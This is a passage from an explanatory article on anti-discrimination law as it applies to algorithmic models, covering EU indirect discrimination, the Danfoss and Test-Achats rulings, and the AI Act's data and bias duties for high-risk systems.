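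A ruling for the parents would let their lawsuit continue but would not decide whether the district discriminated. It could matter to public agencies that adjust a model to narrow a gap, because someone could challenge their motives even if every group's results looked proportionate. The case is about intent, and a ruling would not directly change the three steps under Title VII.

### European law

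In the European Union, a practice can be unlawful indirect discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate. EU directives apply the concept when an apparently neutral rule would put people of, for instance, a particular sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The organization must then show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU law sets no general four-fifths threshold. A court can consider statistics, but people can also show, before any figures exist, that a rule is likely to disadvantage a group.

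The test of necessity can be hard to meet. For example, a city would have trouble showing that a fraud model like Amsterdam's was necessary if the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding errors.

Secrecy can also count against an organization. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), women at a Danish company earned less on average than men, and workers couldn't tell how the company calculated individual pay. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer in this situation must prove that its pay system doesn't discriminate. The same reasoning could help people challenge a score when they can't see how it was calculated, though they would still need evidence of a gap between groups.

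Accuracy is not always a defence. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums because their average risks differed. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had allowed this, even for insurers whose statistics were sound. Setting premiums by sex is direct discrimination, which EU law seldom allows organizations to justify.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of "high-risk" systems that apply before anyone complains. These systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must check their data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Under strict conditions, developers can use sensitive information such as ethnic origin to detect and correct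 bias, which many American lenders are afraid to do. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these systems until as late as December 2027.

The Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or say how large a gap is acceptable, so a developer can comply with the data rules and still face a discrimination claim. Representative, error-free data would not have prevented the hospital's mistake either. The Act addresses that problem more directly by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. A company that uses cost to represent medical need would have to write that down.
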